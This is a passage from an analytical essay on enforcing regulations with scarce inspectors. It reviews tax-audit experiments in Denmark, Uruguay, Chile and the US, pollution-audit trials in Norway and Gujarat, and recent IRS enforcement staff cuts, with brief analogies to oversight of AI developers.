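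In the 2,500-firm example, the agency could publish a list of 500 firms that it will punish before any others. Even if all 500 violated, each would face an expected penalty of $400,000, which is enough to make them all comply. That would leave all 200 sanctions for the other 2,000 firms, so their violators would face a higher risk, and the number of violators would fall gradually from about 1,447 towards 1,000. The agency could then add another 500 firms to the list, and those would comply too. The remaining 1,500 would be too few to sustain the bad outcome, which requires at least 2,000. Within a few years every firm would comply, and the agency could go back to treating them all alike.

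Lando and Shavell's argument requires that the firms on the list know they are on it and cannot escape it, for example by shifting the regulated activity to a sister company. If the agency could hire as many inspectors as it liked at the same cost each, it would do better to enforce equally against everyone. The agency also cannot list a firm it doesn't know about, so firms that never file escape.

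### Closer scrutiny of past violators

An agency can also choose the group using firms' own compliance records. Harrington's 1988 scheme treats recent violators more harshly by dividing firms into a lenient group and a strict one. The agency moves any firm it catches violating the rules into the strict group.

One of Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory treatments shows how moving participants between a lenient and a strict group gets more compliance from a given fine. Participants in the lenient group faced a 20 per cent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars. In the strict group the chance was 50 per cent and the fine was 300. Complying cost 200, so in any single period a participant in the strict group would do better to violate, which cost 150 on average. But complying also gave a 45 per cent chance of returning to the lenient group, where violating cost only 10 on average.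 The best plan was therefore to violate in the lenient group and comply in the strict one. Participants tended to do this, complying 11 per cent of the time in the lenient group and 63 per cent in the strict one.

That plan works poorly for an agency with many new firms. If newcomers start in the lenient group, those with moderate compliance costs do best to violate until an inspector first catches them. Catching them takes an average of five years at a coverage rate of 20 per cent and twenty years at 5 per cent. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, notes that Harrington's results assume identical firms with known compliance costs and need not hold otherwise.

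Estimates for US air pollution nevertheless suggest that escalating scrutiny and fines is very valuable. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA and the states can designate a plant a high priority violator, which brings more scrutiny and larger fines. A draft of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2019) describes a Texas refinery that received this designation after a leak in 2011. When it had another minor release in 2012, officials doubled the fine. The refinery lost the designation after making two investments in pollution control, and scrutiny returned to normal in 2013.

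The draft uses records from 2007 to 2013 on virtually all industrial facilities in the most polluting sectors. The researchers inferred the burden of fines, inspections and high priority status from plants' investment decisions, then simulated a system without escalation. In the published version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated that pollution damages would rise by 164 per cent under such a system if total fines stayed the same. Fines would have to rise by 519 per cent to hold damages constant.

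These results come from a simulation, not an actual policy change. In the model, each plant responds only to the regulator, so any protection that violators give one another is left out. The model also describes plants that officials already know and inspect, while an agency facing rapid growth may have no record of most of the firms it regulates.

### Do firms know how many others are violating?

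Violations spread as they do in the table only if firms notice that their risk of punishment has fallen. Commuters can see the other cars and the tickets on them, but a chemical company cannot see whether its competitors' discharge reports are true, and it would not have found a noncompliance rate in EPA's annual enforcement reports. Kleiman cautions that offenders may not notice even large changes in the chance of punishment. Nyborg and Telle assume that managers expect the same penalty as last year.

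Firms could still learn indirectly, from how often the agency penalises them or from consultants who serve several companies. If they learn slowly, a collapse takes longer, which gives the agency time to react. Recovery also takes longer, unless the agency publicises what it is doing. Firms may also find it easier than commuters to act together. Kleiman thought his reformed car park was safe because drivers were unlikely to organise a mass violation, but firms in one industry often share a trade association and law firms.

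The share of honest firms in an industry matters as much as the flow of information. If 30 per cent of the 2,500 firms always comply, only 1,750 respond to the expected penalty, and the bad outcome disappears. It returns once the industry grows past about 2,860 firms, assuming the newcomers are equally honest. Nyborg and Telle suggest that the press may cover a single prosecution heavily but pay little attention to each case when almost every firm is in court, which can weaken reputational penalties as well.

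Cason and Gangadharan's participants responded less abruptly than theory predicts. If firms do the same, the jump between outcomes will be less sharp than in the table, and there may be only one outcome.

None of these works follows an industry of regulated firms across a tipping point. Bond and Hagerty, Casagrande and Spallone, and Nyborg and Telle derive the two outcomes mathematically. Kleiman's practical examples, a probation programme called HOPE and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point, involved individual offenders whom officials could warn face to face. Cason and Gangadharan point out that field research is difficult partly because nobody has reliable compliance data for firms that inspectors did not visit.

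An agency that sees most violations could watch its backlog for signs of trouble. In the industry that starts with 700 violators, the agency issues 200 sanctions in every year of the table, while known violations that go unpunished rise from 500 to 1,550.

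## Tax experiments

Tax offices know what nearly every filer declared, and they can audit some filers at random. Economists have used these records and random audits to test whether people comply more when an audit becomes more likely, and whether people know how likely an audit is.

### Audits and audit threats in Denmark

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danes who file income tax returns. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit, and the stated probability of an audit varied between letters.

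Third parties, such as employers, report most Danish income to the tax authority. The working paper *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2010) put evasion at 0.3 per cent for this income and 37 per cent for income that only the taxpayer reports. Overall evasion was only about 2 per cent because third parties reported 95 per cent of all income. The true rate for self-reported income may be higher, since auditors can count only the evasion they find.

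Audited people declared substantially more self-reported income the following year. Kleven and colleagues infer that an audit raises a person's estimate of the chance of another. It may also teach people which claims the authority rejects, which would raise declared income even if they expected no further audits. The letters also raised self-reported income, by more when the stated probability of an audit was higher. Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes behave much as the rational model predicts, once the model distinguishes income the authority already knows about from income it doesn't.

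### Stated and perceived risk in Uruguay

The Danish filers were individuals, and most had little income they could hide. Small firms that paid value-added tax (VAT) in Uruguay had far more opportunity to evade tax. A firm owes VAT on the difference between its sales and its purchases. Uruguay's invoices were on paper, so the tax office could compare one firm's records with another's only during an audit. One estimate put VAT evasion at 26 per cent.

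*Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment, run with the tax office, in which 20,440 firms received certified letters in 2015. About three-quarters of the firms had five employees or fewer. In the main sample of 16,392 firms, a control group received a standard letter, and the rest received the same letter with one added message.

| Added message | Increase in VAT payments, first year | Second year |
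|---|---|---|
| Audit probability and penalty rate, from records of similar firms | 7.0% | About half as large |
| Evading tax doubles the chance of an audit | 7.1% | About half as large |
| Public services that less evasion would pay for | 5.1% | 0.4% |

If these firms evaded tax at close to the estimated national rate, a 7 per cent rise in payments means they stopped about a quarter of their evasion.

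The researchers used the first message to test whether the size of the risk matters. It gave each firm a probability that the tax office would audit that year's return within the next three years. To give similar firms different figures without deceiving anyone, the researchers calculated each figure from a random sample of fifty comparable firms. Chance differences between the samples produced probabilities from 2 to 25 per cent. The letter's effect was about the same across this range. On average, each additional percentage point went with a 0.06 per cent fall in VAT payments, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. A standard model of tax evasion, fitted to Uruguayan conditions, predicted a rise of about 4.5 per cent. The stated penalty, which ranged from 15 to 68 per cent of the unpaid tax, made no detectable difference either.

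Bergolo and colleagues also tried a direct threat on 4,048 firms that the tax office considered high-risk. Half were told they had a 25 per cent chance of an audit the following year and the other half a 50 per cent chance, and the tax office committed to auditing at those rates. Again, the two groups' payments did not differ significantly.

These results are stronger evidence against the standard model's prediction than against firms responding to the stated risk at all. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, extends to 0.41 per cent more VAT for each percentage point of stated risk. Raising the stated risk from 2 to 25 per cent could therefore increase payments by about 9 per cent, more than the average effect of the letter. Among the high-risk firms, the central estimate implies that those facing a 50 per cent chance paid about 5 per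 cent more than those facing 25 per cent. This difference could be due to random variation, but it would matter to a tax office if it were real.

Nine months after the letters went out, the researchers surveyed some of the firms. Those that had received no audit figures put the chance of an audit within three years at 40.7 per cent on average. The actual figure was 11.7 per cent, or roughly 4 per cent a year. Their average estimate of the penalty was 30.5 per cent, almost exactly the actual 30.6. Firms whose letters had included the audit figures put the chance of an audit at 35.2 per cent on average. The figures apparently made audits seem less likely, yet firms that received them paid more tax.

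Bergolo and colleagues attribute this to fear, arguing that a reminder about audits frightens owners into paying without working out the odds. They acknowledge that firms which had started paying more tax may have expected fewer audits for that reason. The survey was also small, with 137 firms in the comparison group and 365 that had received the figures. In the comparison group, 42 per cent of answers were exactly 50 per cent, which can be a way of saying "I don't know". Without those answers, the average answer was still 34.1 per cent, almost three times the actual risk.

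### Slow learning or indifference

Kleven and colleagues conclude that taxpayers respond to the probability of an audit, and Bergolo and colleagues conclude that they don't, but the measured effects differ less than the conclusions do. In Kleven and colleagues' Danish experiment, some letters gave a 50 per cent chance of an audit and others said that an audit was certain. According to Bergolo and colleagues, raising the probability from 50 to 100 per cent increased reported income by 0.025 per cent and tax by 0.05 per cent. Bergolo and colleagues could not have detected an effect that small in their Uruguayan data.

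The two results may still have different causes. The Danish letters went to wage earners, who had little left to declare even if frightened, while the Uruguayan firms had plenty. Some Danes were also told that they would certainly be audited, whereas no Uruguayan firm was told that its chance of an audit was above 50 per cent. Kleiman's argument that people notice certainty sooner than a change in the odds would fit both results. Bergolo and colleagues cite a German church-tax experiment in which letters mentioning audit probabilities of 10, 20 and 50 per cent also had indistinguishable effects.

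If firms do not respond to the stated probability, a fall in the coverage rate may have little effect on compliance until they notice it. In the 200-inspection example, firms reacted fully to every fall in coverage because the model assumed they knew the rate. An owner who believes the risk is 40 per cent when it is 12 may keep paying when it drops to 6.

Firms would find it hard to notice such a drop from their own experience. If the annual chance of an audit falls from 4 to 2 per cent, the chance of going ten years without one rises from 66 to 82 per cent, so most firms would see no audit in either case. An accountant with 100 clients would see about two audits a year instead of four, and might suspect a change within a few years. Firms that share accountants could therefore learn of the drop much faster than firms that rely on their own history.

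Some evidence suggests that firms do learn. Uruguayan firms audited in the previous three years put their chance of an audit at 63.9 per cent, compared with 38.1 per cent among other firms. Each extra percentage point of audit risk stated in the letters also appeared to raise perceived risk by about 0.4 points nine months later, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. It remains unclear whether these beliefs affect how much tax firms pay.

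If firms are slow to learn, they will start paying less once they realise that audits have become rarer, but if they are indifferent to the odds of an audit, they will keep paying. Researchers would need to follow the beliefs and payments of the same firms for several years to tell which explanation is right. The Uruguayan survey was anonymous and linked each response only to the type of letter the firm had received, so the researchers could not match owners' beliefs with their tax payments.

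A better experiment would randomly assign firms to a high or a low audit rate for perhaps five years, and tell half of each group its rate every year. If firms are slow to learn their audit rate, payments would soon differ between the two informed groups, and only later between the uninformed ones. If firms are indifferent to the rate, even the two informed groups would pay the same. The experiment would also need a group that knew it faced no audits. The lowest rate in the Uruguayan letters was 2 per cent, and an owner who treats 2 and 25 per cent alike may still react to zero.

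New firms are another gap in this evidence. The firms in the Uruguayan sample had been registered with the tax office for fifteen years on average. Their exaggerated idea of the audit risk may come from years of hearing about other people's audits, and a newly covered firm would not have that experience. New firms might fear audits less, or they might fear them more because they know nothing about the agency.

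### What a paper trail adds

An audit threat changes how likely a firm thinks an audit is, while a record held by someone else makes an audit more likely to find the violation. VAT creates such records when the buyer is a business, because a business can deduct the VAT on its purchases and so wants a receipt from its supplier. The supplier's sale then also appears in the customer's books. Shoppers cannot deduct VAT and have little reason to ask for a receipt, so a bakery's sales to restaurants leave a paper trail that its sales over the counter do not.

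Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, used this difference in an experiment with 445,734 Chilean firms. The tax authority wrote to about 102,000 of them, chosen at random, telling them that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms received no letter. Among firms that received the audit letter, the median VAT payment rose by about 12 per cent at first, but the effect disappeared after about 15 months. A letter about the authority's website, sent to 18,519 other firms, had no such effect, so the increase came from the audit threat rather than from receiving official post.

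Pomeranz also looked at 133,156 firms that sold both to consumers and to other businesses. The threatening letter raised by 1.33 percentage points the share of firms declaring more consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. For sales to businesses, the increase was only 0.12 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Pomeranz's explanation is that firms already declared most of their sales to businesses, because they expected an auditor to find them in the customers' records, and so had little to correct when the letter came.

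The comparison holds constant everything about the firm, including its honesty and appetite for risk, but not other differences between the two kinds of sale. Some owners may have thought the letter was mainly about shop sales, although Pomeranz found no sign of this in interviews before the mailing.

In a second experiment, Pomeranz studied 5,600 very small firms, mostly rural, that the authority suspected of evasion. Half received advance notice of an audit. Administrative delays and an earthquake meant that auditors reached only 27 per cent of the firms, but among those they reached, the firms with and without notice were similar in most respects. The auditors recorded the names of these firms' suppliers and customers. Suppliers of the firms with notice became about 4 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, while customers showed no significant change. A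 firm that expects an audit wants its purchases recorded, and its supplier then has to declare the sale. One notice can therefore affect companies that no official has contacted, which helps an agency with few staff.

The Chilean paper trail still depended on auditors. Most firms kept handwritten books that officials could see only by auditing them, so the trail deterred evasion only as long as firms thought officials might compare their books. For this reason, Pomeranz considers the usual description of VAT as "self-enforcing" misleading. If the number of firms grows and the number of auditors doesn't, this kind of trail should become somewhat less effective at deterring evasion, at least once firms notice.

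When third parties send their records directly to the agency, software can compare them with what taxpayers report. Chile's tax authority held such records for very large firms and for some that filed online, and each year it wrote to the roughly 50,000 taxpayers with the largest discrepancies. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) automatically compares the wages workers report with those their employers report, and sends corrected tax bills. An increase in taxpayers then adds much less to auditors' work, provided that employers file. For AI rules, the nearest equivalent to the employer might be a cloud or chip supplier.

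Pomeranz calculated that letters to the smallest firms raised extra revenue of up to 24 times their marginal cost, leaving out fixed costs and any harm to the authority's reputation. A second wave of letters five months later worked at least as well as the first. But Pomeranz doubts that an authority can keep sending threats without doing more audits, because firms may stop believing the threats.

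### Misreporting by type of income in the United States

The IRS regularly estimates the tax gap, the difference between the tax that people owe and the tax that they pay voluntarily and on time. Its figures show the same pattern as Denmark's. IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023) gives these rates of misreporting for individual income, based on the tax years 2014 to 2016:

| What the IRS receives from others | Share of income misreported |
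|---|---|
| Substantial reporting, with tax withheld before payment, as with wages | 1% |
| Substantial reporting, without withholding | 6% |
| Little or no reporting, as with sole proprietors' profits | 55% |

The IRS announced its most recent tax gap estimate, $696 billion for tax year 2022, in October 2024 (IRS 2024). Voluntary, on-time payments covered about 85 per cent of the tax owed. The next update was due in autumn 2025. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Johnson wrote in 2026 that the IRS still listed it as delayed and that the delay will make it harder to judge the effect of recent staff cuts.

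The 85 per cent rate has barely changed between editions, but this is not evidence that compliance held up, because the 2021 and 2022 projections both rely on audits from 2014 to 2016. For 2021, the IRS generally assumed that people misreported at the same rates as in those years and scaled up the amounts in line with reported tax. For 2022, it adjusted the audit results for later filing patterns. If misreporting has increased since 2016, these projections would largely miss it.

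The drop from 55 to 6 per cent does not measure what third-party reporting would achieve if Congress extended it to sole proprietors, because wages and business profits differ in other ways. A proprietor has to work out deductible expenses and can make honest mistakes that an employee has no chance to make. People who want to evade tax may also choose work that leaves few records. And governments tend to require reporting where it is easiest, from employers and banks with good accounts, so the remaining income may be unusually hard to monitor.

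The evidence for the three rates also differs in quality. An auditor can check wages against an employer's records, but some unreported cash income leaves no record. The IRS uses a statistical model to estimate what its auditors missed, so the 55 per cent figure depends partly on that model.

Denmark's random audits avoid the bias that arises when auditors pick people they suspect, but third-party reporting was not randomly assigned, so differences between kinds of income could still affect the results. The Chilean study comes closer to a causal estimate by comparing sales within the same firm, and its audit notices show directly how enforcement pressure on firms affects their suppliers. A full test would require the customers of randomly chosen firms to report their purchases to the tax office. It would then measure the firms' total tax payments, not just their declared sales, because a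 firm that can no longer hide its sales might start to exaggerate its costs.

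## Pollution experiments

A tax auditor can check an old return against invoices and bank statements, but wastewater has usually left the plant by the time an inspector arrives. An environmental agency therefore depends on measurements taken by the firm, an auditor the firm has hired or the agency's own staff. Economists and agencies in Norway and the Indian state of Gujarat have compared these sources in randomised experiments.

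### Self-audits and visits in Norway

Norway restricts hazardous substances, such as heavy metals, in manufactured goods. Until 2007 its environmental agency rarely enforced these rules without a tip. It then obtained a list from the customs authority of about 2,000 firms that imported electronics, toys, building products and similar goods from Asia. Officials knew little about how well these firms complied, so they sorted them into groups, put each group in random order and worked down the lists. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012) analyses the 534 audits they carried out up to 2010. The importers resemble the newcomers missing from the Uruguayan tax data, because the law already applied to them but few had probably ever been audited.

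In 420 of the audits, the firm filled in a form of about eight pages and posted it to the agency. In the other 114, an official visited the firm and filled in the same form. Staff then evaluated all the forms, which did not show the type of audit. They found at least one violation at 54 per cent of the firms that officials had visited, but at only 30 per cent of those that had audited themselves. Since chance decided which firms got a visit, both groups should have broken the rules about equally often. Self-audits therefore missed about 44 per cent of the violators that a visit would have exposed. (Telle's text says that self-audits caught 80 per cent fewer, but that is the reverse comparison: visits caught 80 per cent more.)

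These firms may not all have lied. Telle notes that some may not have known the rules, perhaps because they preferred not to, and that the two types of audit may pick up different violations. The agency also didn't record how serious each violation was, so the unreported ones could be mostly trivial. But an agency relying on the self-audits would have estimated compliance at 70 per cent, while the estimate from visits was 46 per cent.

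To see whether audits change behaviour, the agency audited many of the same firms again the following year. Officials found violations at 41 per cent of firms that had not been audited the year before and at 26 per cent of those that had. The improvement was larger after a visit (28 percentage points) than after a self-audit (12 points). Two consecutive years of audits were associated with a 23-point improvement, so the second audit seems to have added less than the first.

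An audit may make a firm expect more audits, or it may teach the firm what the law requires. Some of the improvement may also be only in what firms reported. Most audits were self-audits, and a firm that had already completed the form once would know better which answers counted as violations. The result held when Telle allowed for the type of the later audit, but that doesn't rule out this kind of learning.

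The agency also tested the effect of announcing audits. It wrote to randomly chosen importers that it would audit more firms, that it might report serious violations to the police, and that firms had to pay for their own audits. It began the audits within a few months and found violations at 41 per cent of the audited firms that had received the letter and 33 per cent of those that had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

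Telle suspects that the agency's habit of warning violators first explains this, since a firm can stay ignorant of the rules until an inspector comes and then cooperate. In Nyborg and Telle's earlier model, warnings didn't encourage firms to wait, because the model assumed that complying late cost more than complying on time. If Telle is right about the importers, that assumption didn't hold for them. But the letter didn't state the probability of an audit, and some managers may not have read or believed it.

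### How far to trust 534 audits

The sample is large enough for the main comparison. The 24-point gap between visits and self-audits has a standard error of 5, which puts the true gap between about 14 and 34 points. The 15-point improvement after an audit is also too large to attribute to chance.

The announcement result is much weaker. Adjusted for the groups from which the agency drew firms, the letter's estimated effect is a 2-point increase in violations, with a standard error of 6. The trial therefore detected no effect, but the letter could still have reduced violations by 10 points, almost a third of the rate among firms that didn't receive it.

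Some firms on the customs list had closed or stopped importing, and a few never returned the form. Among 31 firms that failed to submit an audit one year but submitted one the next, Telle found a violation rate close to that of firms the agency had not audited. This is some evidence that the missing firms weren't unusually likely to break the rule. The trial covers only one rule in one country, and Telle calls for more trials like it.

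If the estimates are right, the programme had little effect on the importers as a whole. The agency made about 38 visits and ordered 140 self-audits a year. If each visit cut the chance of a violation by 28 percentage points and each self-audit cut it by 12, together they would prevent about 27 violations the next year, equal to 1.4 per cent of the firms on the list. With twice as many importers and the same staff, the agency would still prevent about 27 violations, but this would equal only 0.7 per cent of firms. Growth would therefore do little harm to compliance, because little of it depended on the visits and self-audits.

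### Auditors whom the plant pays

Regulators can also stretch a small staff by making firms hire private auditors. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to pay for a yearly audit because inspections seemed to be failing. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the Board.

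The audit system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The Board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But the plant still chose the auditor and negotiated the fee. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably skipped some tests. Several of the most reputable auditors told the researchers that they had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit. The Board thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

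In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the Board tried a different arrangement at 233 plants chosen at random from 473 in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lottery and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges independently repeated the measurements from 20 per cent of the auditors' visits, usually within days. These repeat measurements are called backchecks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the least accurate third of auditors receiving 35,000 rupees and the most accurate third 52,500. The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors, and the researchers arranged backchecks at some of these too.

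| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that backchecks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average biochemical oxygen demand of wastewater at the end | about 300 mg per litre | about 150 mg per litre |
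| Average particulates in boiler smoke at the end | over 250 parts per million | under 200 parts per million |

(Biochemical oxygen demand is a standard measure of organic pollution in water. "Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.)

Audit reports under the old scheme were least accurate for particulates. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, auditors hired by the plants reported 7 per cent of plants over the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Reported readings bunched just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass without looking too good. Some bunching remained under the reformed scheme.

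### Cleaner plants, but few more in compliance

Plants in the reformed scheme cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports the reduction as 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The combined fall in air pollutants was small enough to be due to chance.

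However, the share of readings within the legal limit was 57 per cent among plants that kept their own auditors and only about 3 points higher in the reformed scheme, again a difference that chance could explain. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many of them presumably remained above the limit. They had good reason to cut pollution even so, because the Board reserves its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its water and electricity, for readings far above the limit. A regulator who looked only at the compliance rate would have concluded that the reform had failed.

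The threat was credible because the Board had cut off utilities at almost 10 per cent of plants in the year before the trial. Honest audits might achieve much less where the agency seldom acts on their findings.

Backchecks can catch false reports but don't address missing ones, and the reform did not get more plants to file. In each year, 70 per cent of plants in the reformed scheme submitted an audit, compared with 74 per cent of other plants in the first year and 64 per cent in the second. Many plants that didn't file escaped punishment, usually after claiming that the audit rule didn't apply to them.

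### Which part of the reform worked?

Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once were more accurate at the plants in the reformed scheme, so the improvement came from the new rules, not from a better set of auditors. But the lottery, the higher fee, the central payment and the backchecks all began together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Perhaps auditors became honest because plants could no longer dismiss them, or because someone might repeat their measurements. They may also have taken more samples because the fee now covered the cost.

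The accuracy bonus started a year later, so comparing the two years gives weak evidence of its effect. The auditors had also gained a year's experience by then, and the researchers applied the bonus throughout the reformed scheme, leaving no comparison group without it. Testing the parts of the reform separately would require several groups of plants, including one with the lottery but no backchecks and one with only the higher fee.

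This matters to any agency that wants to adopt only the cheap parts. The lottery requires only a spreadsheet, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that proper audits would add about $400 per plant per year and backchecks another $180. They suggested charging the plants, which would make audit funding grow with the number of firms, but the Board's staff would still have to read the reports and pursue violators.

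The researchers valued the drop in pollution at $7,275 per plant, using pollution taxes in China and Colombia as a guide. They are right to call this estimate tentative, because most of the value comes from particulates, and the trial's evidence is much weaker for air pollution than for water pollution.

They also considered applying Becker's solution of rare checks and heavy penalties to backchecks, but rejected it because when an auditor's penalty depends on only a few measurements, bribing the person who takes them becomes easier and more worthwhile. They expected the reform to matter less for the largest plants, whose auditors are mostly non-profit institutions with reputations to protect.

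In 2015 the Board extended the reform across the state. Its software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. The same conflict of interest exists almost everywhere firms hire their own auditors, including in audits of company accounts and proposed audits of AI developers. How well Gujarat's remedy would work there depends partly on whether someone else can repeat the auditor's measurement as easily as a second engineer can take another water sample.

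### Twice as many inspections

The same researchers tested whether the Board could achieve as much just by inspecting more. They randomly assigned extra visits to about half of a sample of 960 highly polluting plants, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Each plant assigned extra visits was due one in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. Recently retired Board staff made these visits. The Board's regular inspectors still chose their own targets but did not choose where the extra visits went.

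Plants in the treatment group received an average of 3.1 inspections a year, compared with 1.4 in the control group. In their preliminary 2013 analysis, Duflo and colleagues found that the Board also sent treatment plants more than twice as many citations for violations (0.35 per plant against 0.15) and nearly twice as many closure warnings. But actual penalties hardly differed. The Board cut off utilities 0.042 times per plant in the treatment group and 0.040 times in the control group.

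Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, half the effect of the audit reform. The fall was not statistically significant, but the estimate is also consistent with an effect as large as the reform's. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the later, published analysis, found that the plants only slightly increased their compliance.

The extra visits achieved little largely because of which plants they reached. Inspectors found more of the extreme violators when they chose the plants themselves than they did on random visits. They visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. A random visit was more likely to reach a moderate polluter, and the Board would do little more than send that plant a notice. When a random visit did reach an extreme polluter, the Board often already knew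 about the plant.

Duflo and colleagues used the trial to build a model of how the Board chooses its targets. In their simulations, visits that inspectors chose themselves reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

The Gujarat result suggests that choosing plants by lottery can do more harm than letting inspectors choose, because inspectors know things about plants that a lottery doesn't use. People often propose taking the choice away from inspectors because they might favour friends or take bribes. The model assumes that the Board picks its targets to reduce pollution as much as possible, so the threefold advantage depends partly on officials having good motives. The advantage is also an average, and an extra visit would probably do less good because it would go to a plant further down the inspectors' list.

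The inspectors' judgement was also far from perfect. Duflo and colleagues found that the Board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The problem would be worse for an agency whose covered firms were multiplying, because its inspectors would have no experience with the new ones. Such an agency has reason to make some visits at random, even if they reduce little pollution directly, to find out which new firms need watching.

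Better readings may not be enough by themselves. J-PAL describes a later trial in Surat in which 344 factories had devices to send the Board live readings of their particulate emissions. Half of the factories, chosen at random, joined a market for emission permits and cut their emissions by 20 to 30 per cent relative to the rest. The other factories had the same devices, which suggests that factories sending live readings under the old rules could still have cut emissions substantially.

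### When random visits do work

Random inspections have had larger effects elsewhere. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* finds that inspections the US workplace-safety agency assigned at random reduced serious injuries and illnesses by 9 per cent over the next five years. It also uses machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and estimates that sending inspectors there could avert 66 per cent more injuries at inspected workplaces for the same money. This gain, like the gain from targeting in Gujarat, is simulated. Unlike in Gujarat, a statistical prediction selects the workplaces, which could help an agency whose inspectors don't yet know the firms, provided that it has usable data on them.

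The Norwegian visits were also random, and violations fell by more than half the next year. One likely reason is that it was the importers' first visit, whereas most of the Gujarat plants had seen an inspector in the year before the trial. The outcomes also differ, since an importer may be able to correct a violation by changing its paperwork or its supplier, while a dye works has to run its treatment equipment every day. If first visits are the most valuable, an agency with many new firms faces a hard choice between visiting each of them once and returning to the worst of the firms it already knows.

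### What firms volunteer in the United States

The agency ordered the Norwegian importers to audit themselves. EPA's Audit Policy instead offers American firms lower penalties for voluntarily looking for violations and disclosing them. No one has assigned firms to this policy at random, so the evidence comes from comparing disclosed violations with those that officials found.

*Big field, small potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) made this comparison and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. Disclosures were more likely to concern reporting, such as a missing form, than emissions. *Corporate self policing and the environment* reached a similar conclusion with different data. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used the policy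 and whose violations officials had discovered. Large companies were more likely than small ones to disclose.

There are several possible explanations. Firms may confess to paperwork violations and hide worse ones. Those that search for their own violations may also commit fewer serious ones, or inspectors may concentrate on emissions and leave the paperwork for firms to find. Kaplow and Shavell's model supports the first explanation. An agency can spot a missing report fairly easily, so hiding it is risky, and confessing does the firm little harm. Keeping quiet about an undetected discharge is safer, and admitting it may commit the firm to buying new equipment. Neither comparison can show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many serious violations firms hid and inspectors missed.

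It is also unclear how much disclosure depends on regulators watching. *Corporate self policing and the environment* finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase use of the policy, and infers that agencies can do relatively little to encourage it. That inference seems too strong. Officials had caught every company in the comparison group, so those companies had probably received more attention from regulators than most. If inspections do prompt disclosures, a comparison with this group would tend to hide the effect.

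Telle cites surveys in which firms rate environmental agencies as a crucial source of pressure, and worries that a shift towards self-reporting and voluntary disclosure could undermine compliance. The Norwegian trial gives some support to that view. Self-audits improved later compliance, but by less than half as much as visits. The trial had no group of firms that audited themselves without supervision, as the firms that filled in self-audits knew that an official would read the answers and might come to check.

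## Natural experiments

The trials in Norway and Gujarat changed how often officials checked particular firms, but the agencies kept their staff and powers. Natural experiments can show what happens when a government shrinks an agency or moves firms to a different regulator.

### Fewer auditors at the IRS

The IRS's enforcement staff fell by more than a third between the end of September 2024 and 10 January 2026, from 27,217 to 17,517. These employees work in examination, which audits tax returns, and collection, which pursues unpaid tax. The figures come from *Trends in Compliance Activities Through Fiscal Year 2025* (August 2026), a report by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The table draws on the account of that report in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). US fiscal years end on 30 September.

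| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination and collection staff at year-end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Partnership audits started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue from collection | $69.8 billion | $82.1 billion | $81.8 billion |
| Total tax paid | about $4.7 trillion | about $5.1 trillion | $5.3 trillion |

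From fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025, staff fell by about 28 per cent, audit revenue by 35 per cent and the number of individual audits started by 30 per cent, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. Taxgirl's breakdown by income implies a smaller fall in audits, from about 387,000 to 307,000, or 21 per cent. But Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that the IRS's Taxpayer Advocate Service counted more than 120,000 fewer audits, which fits the 30 per cent figure better.

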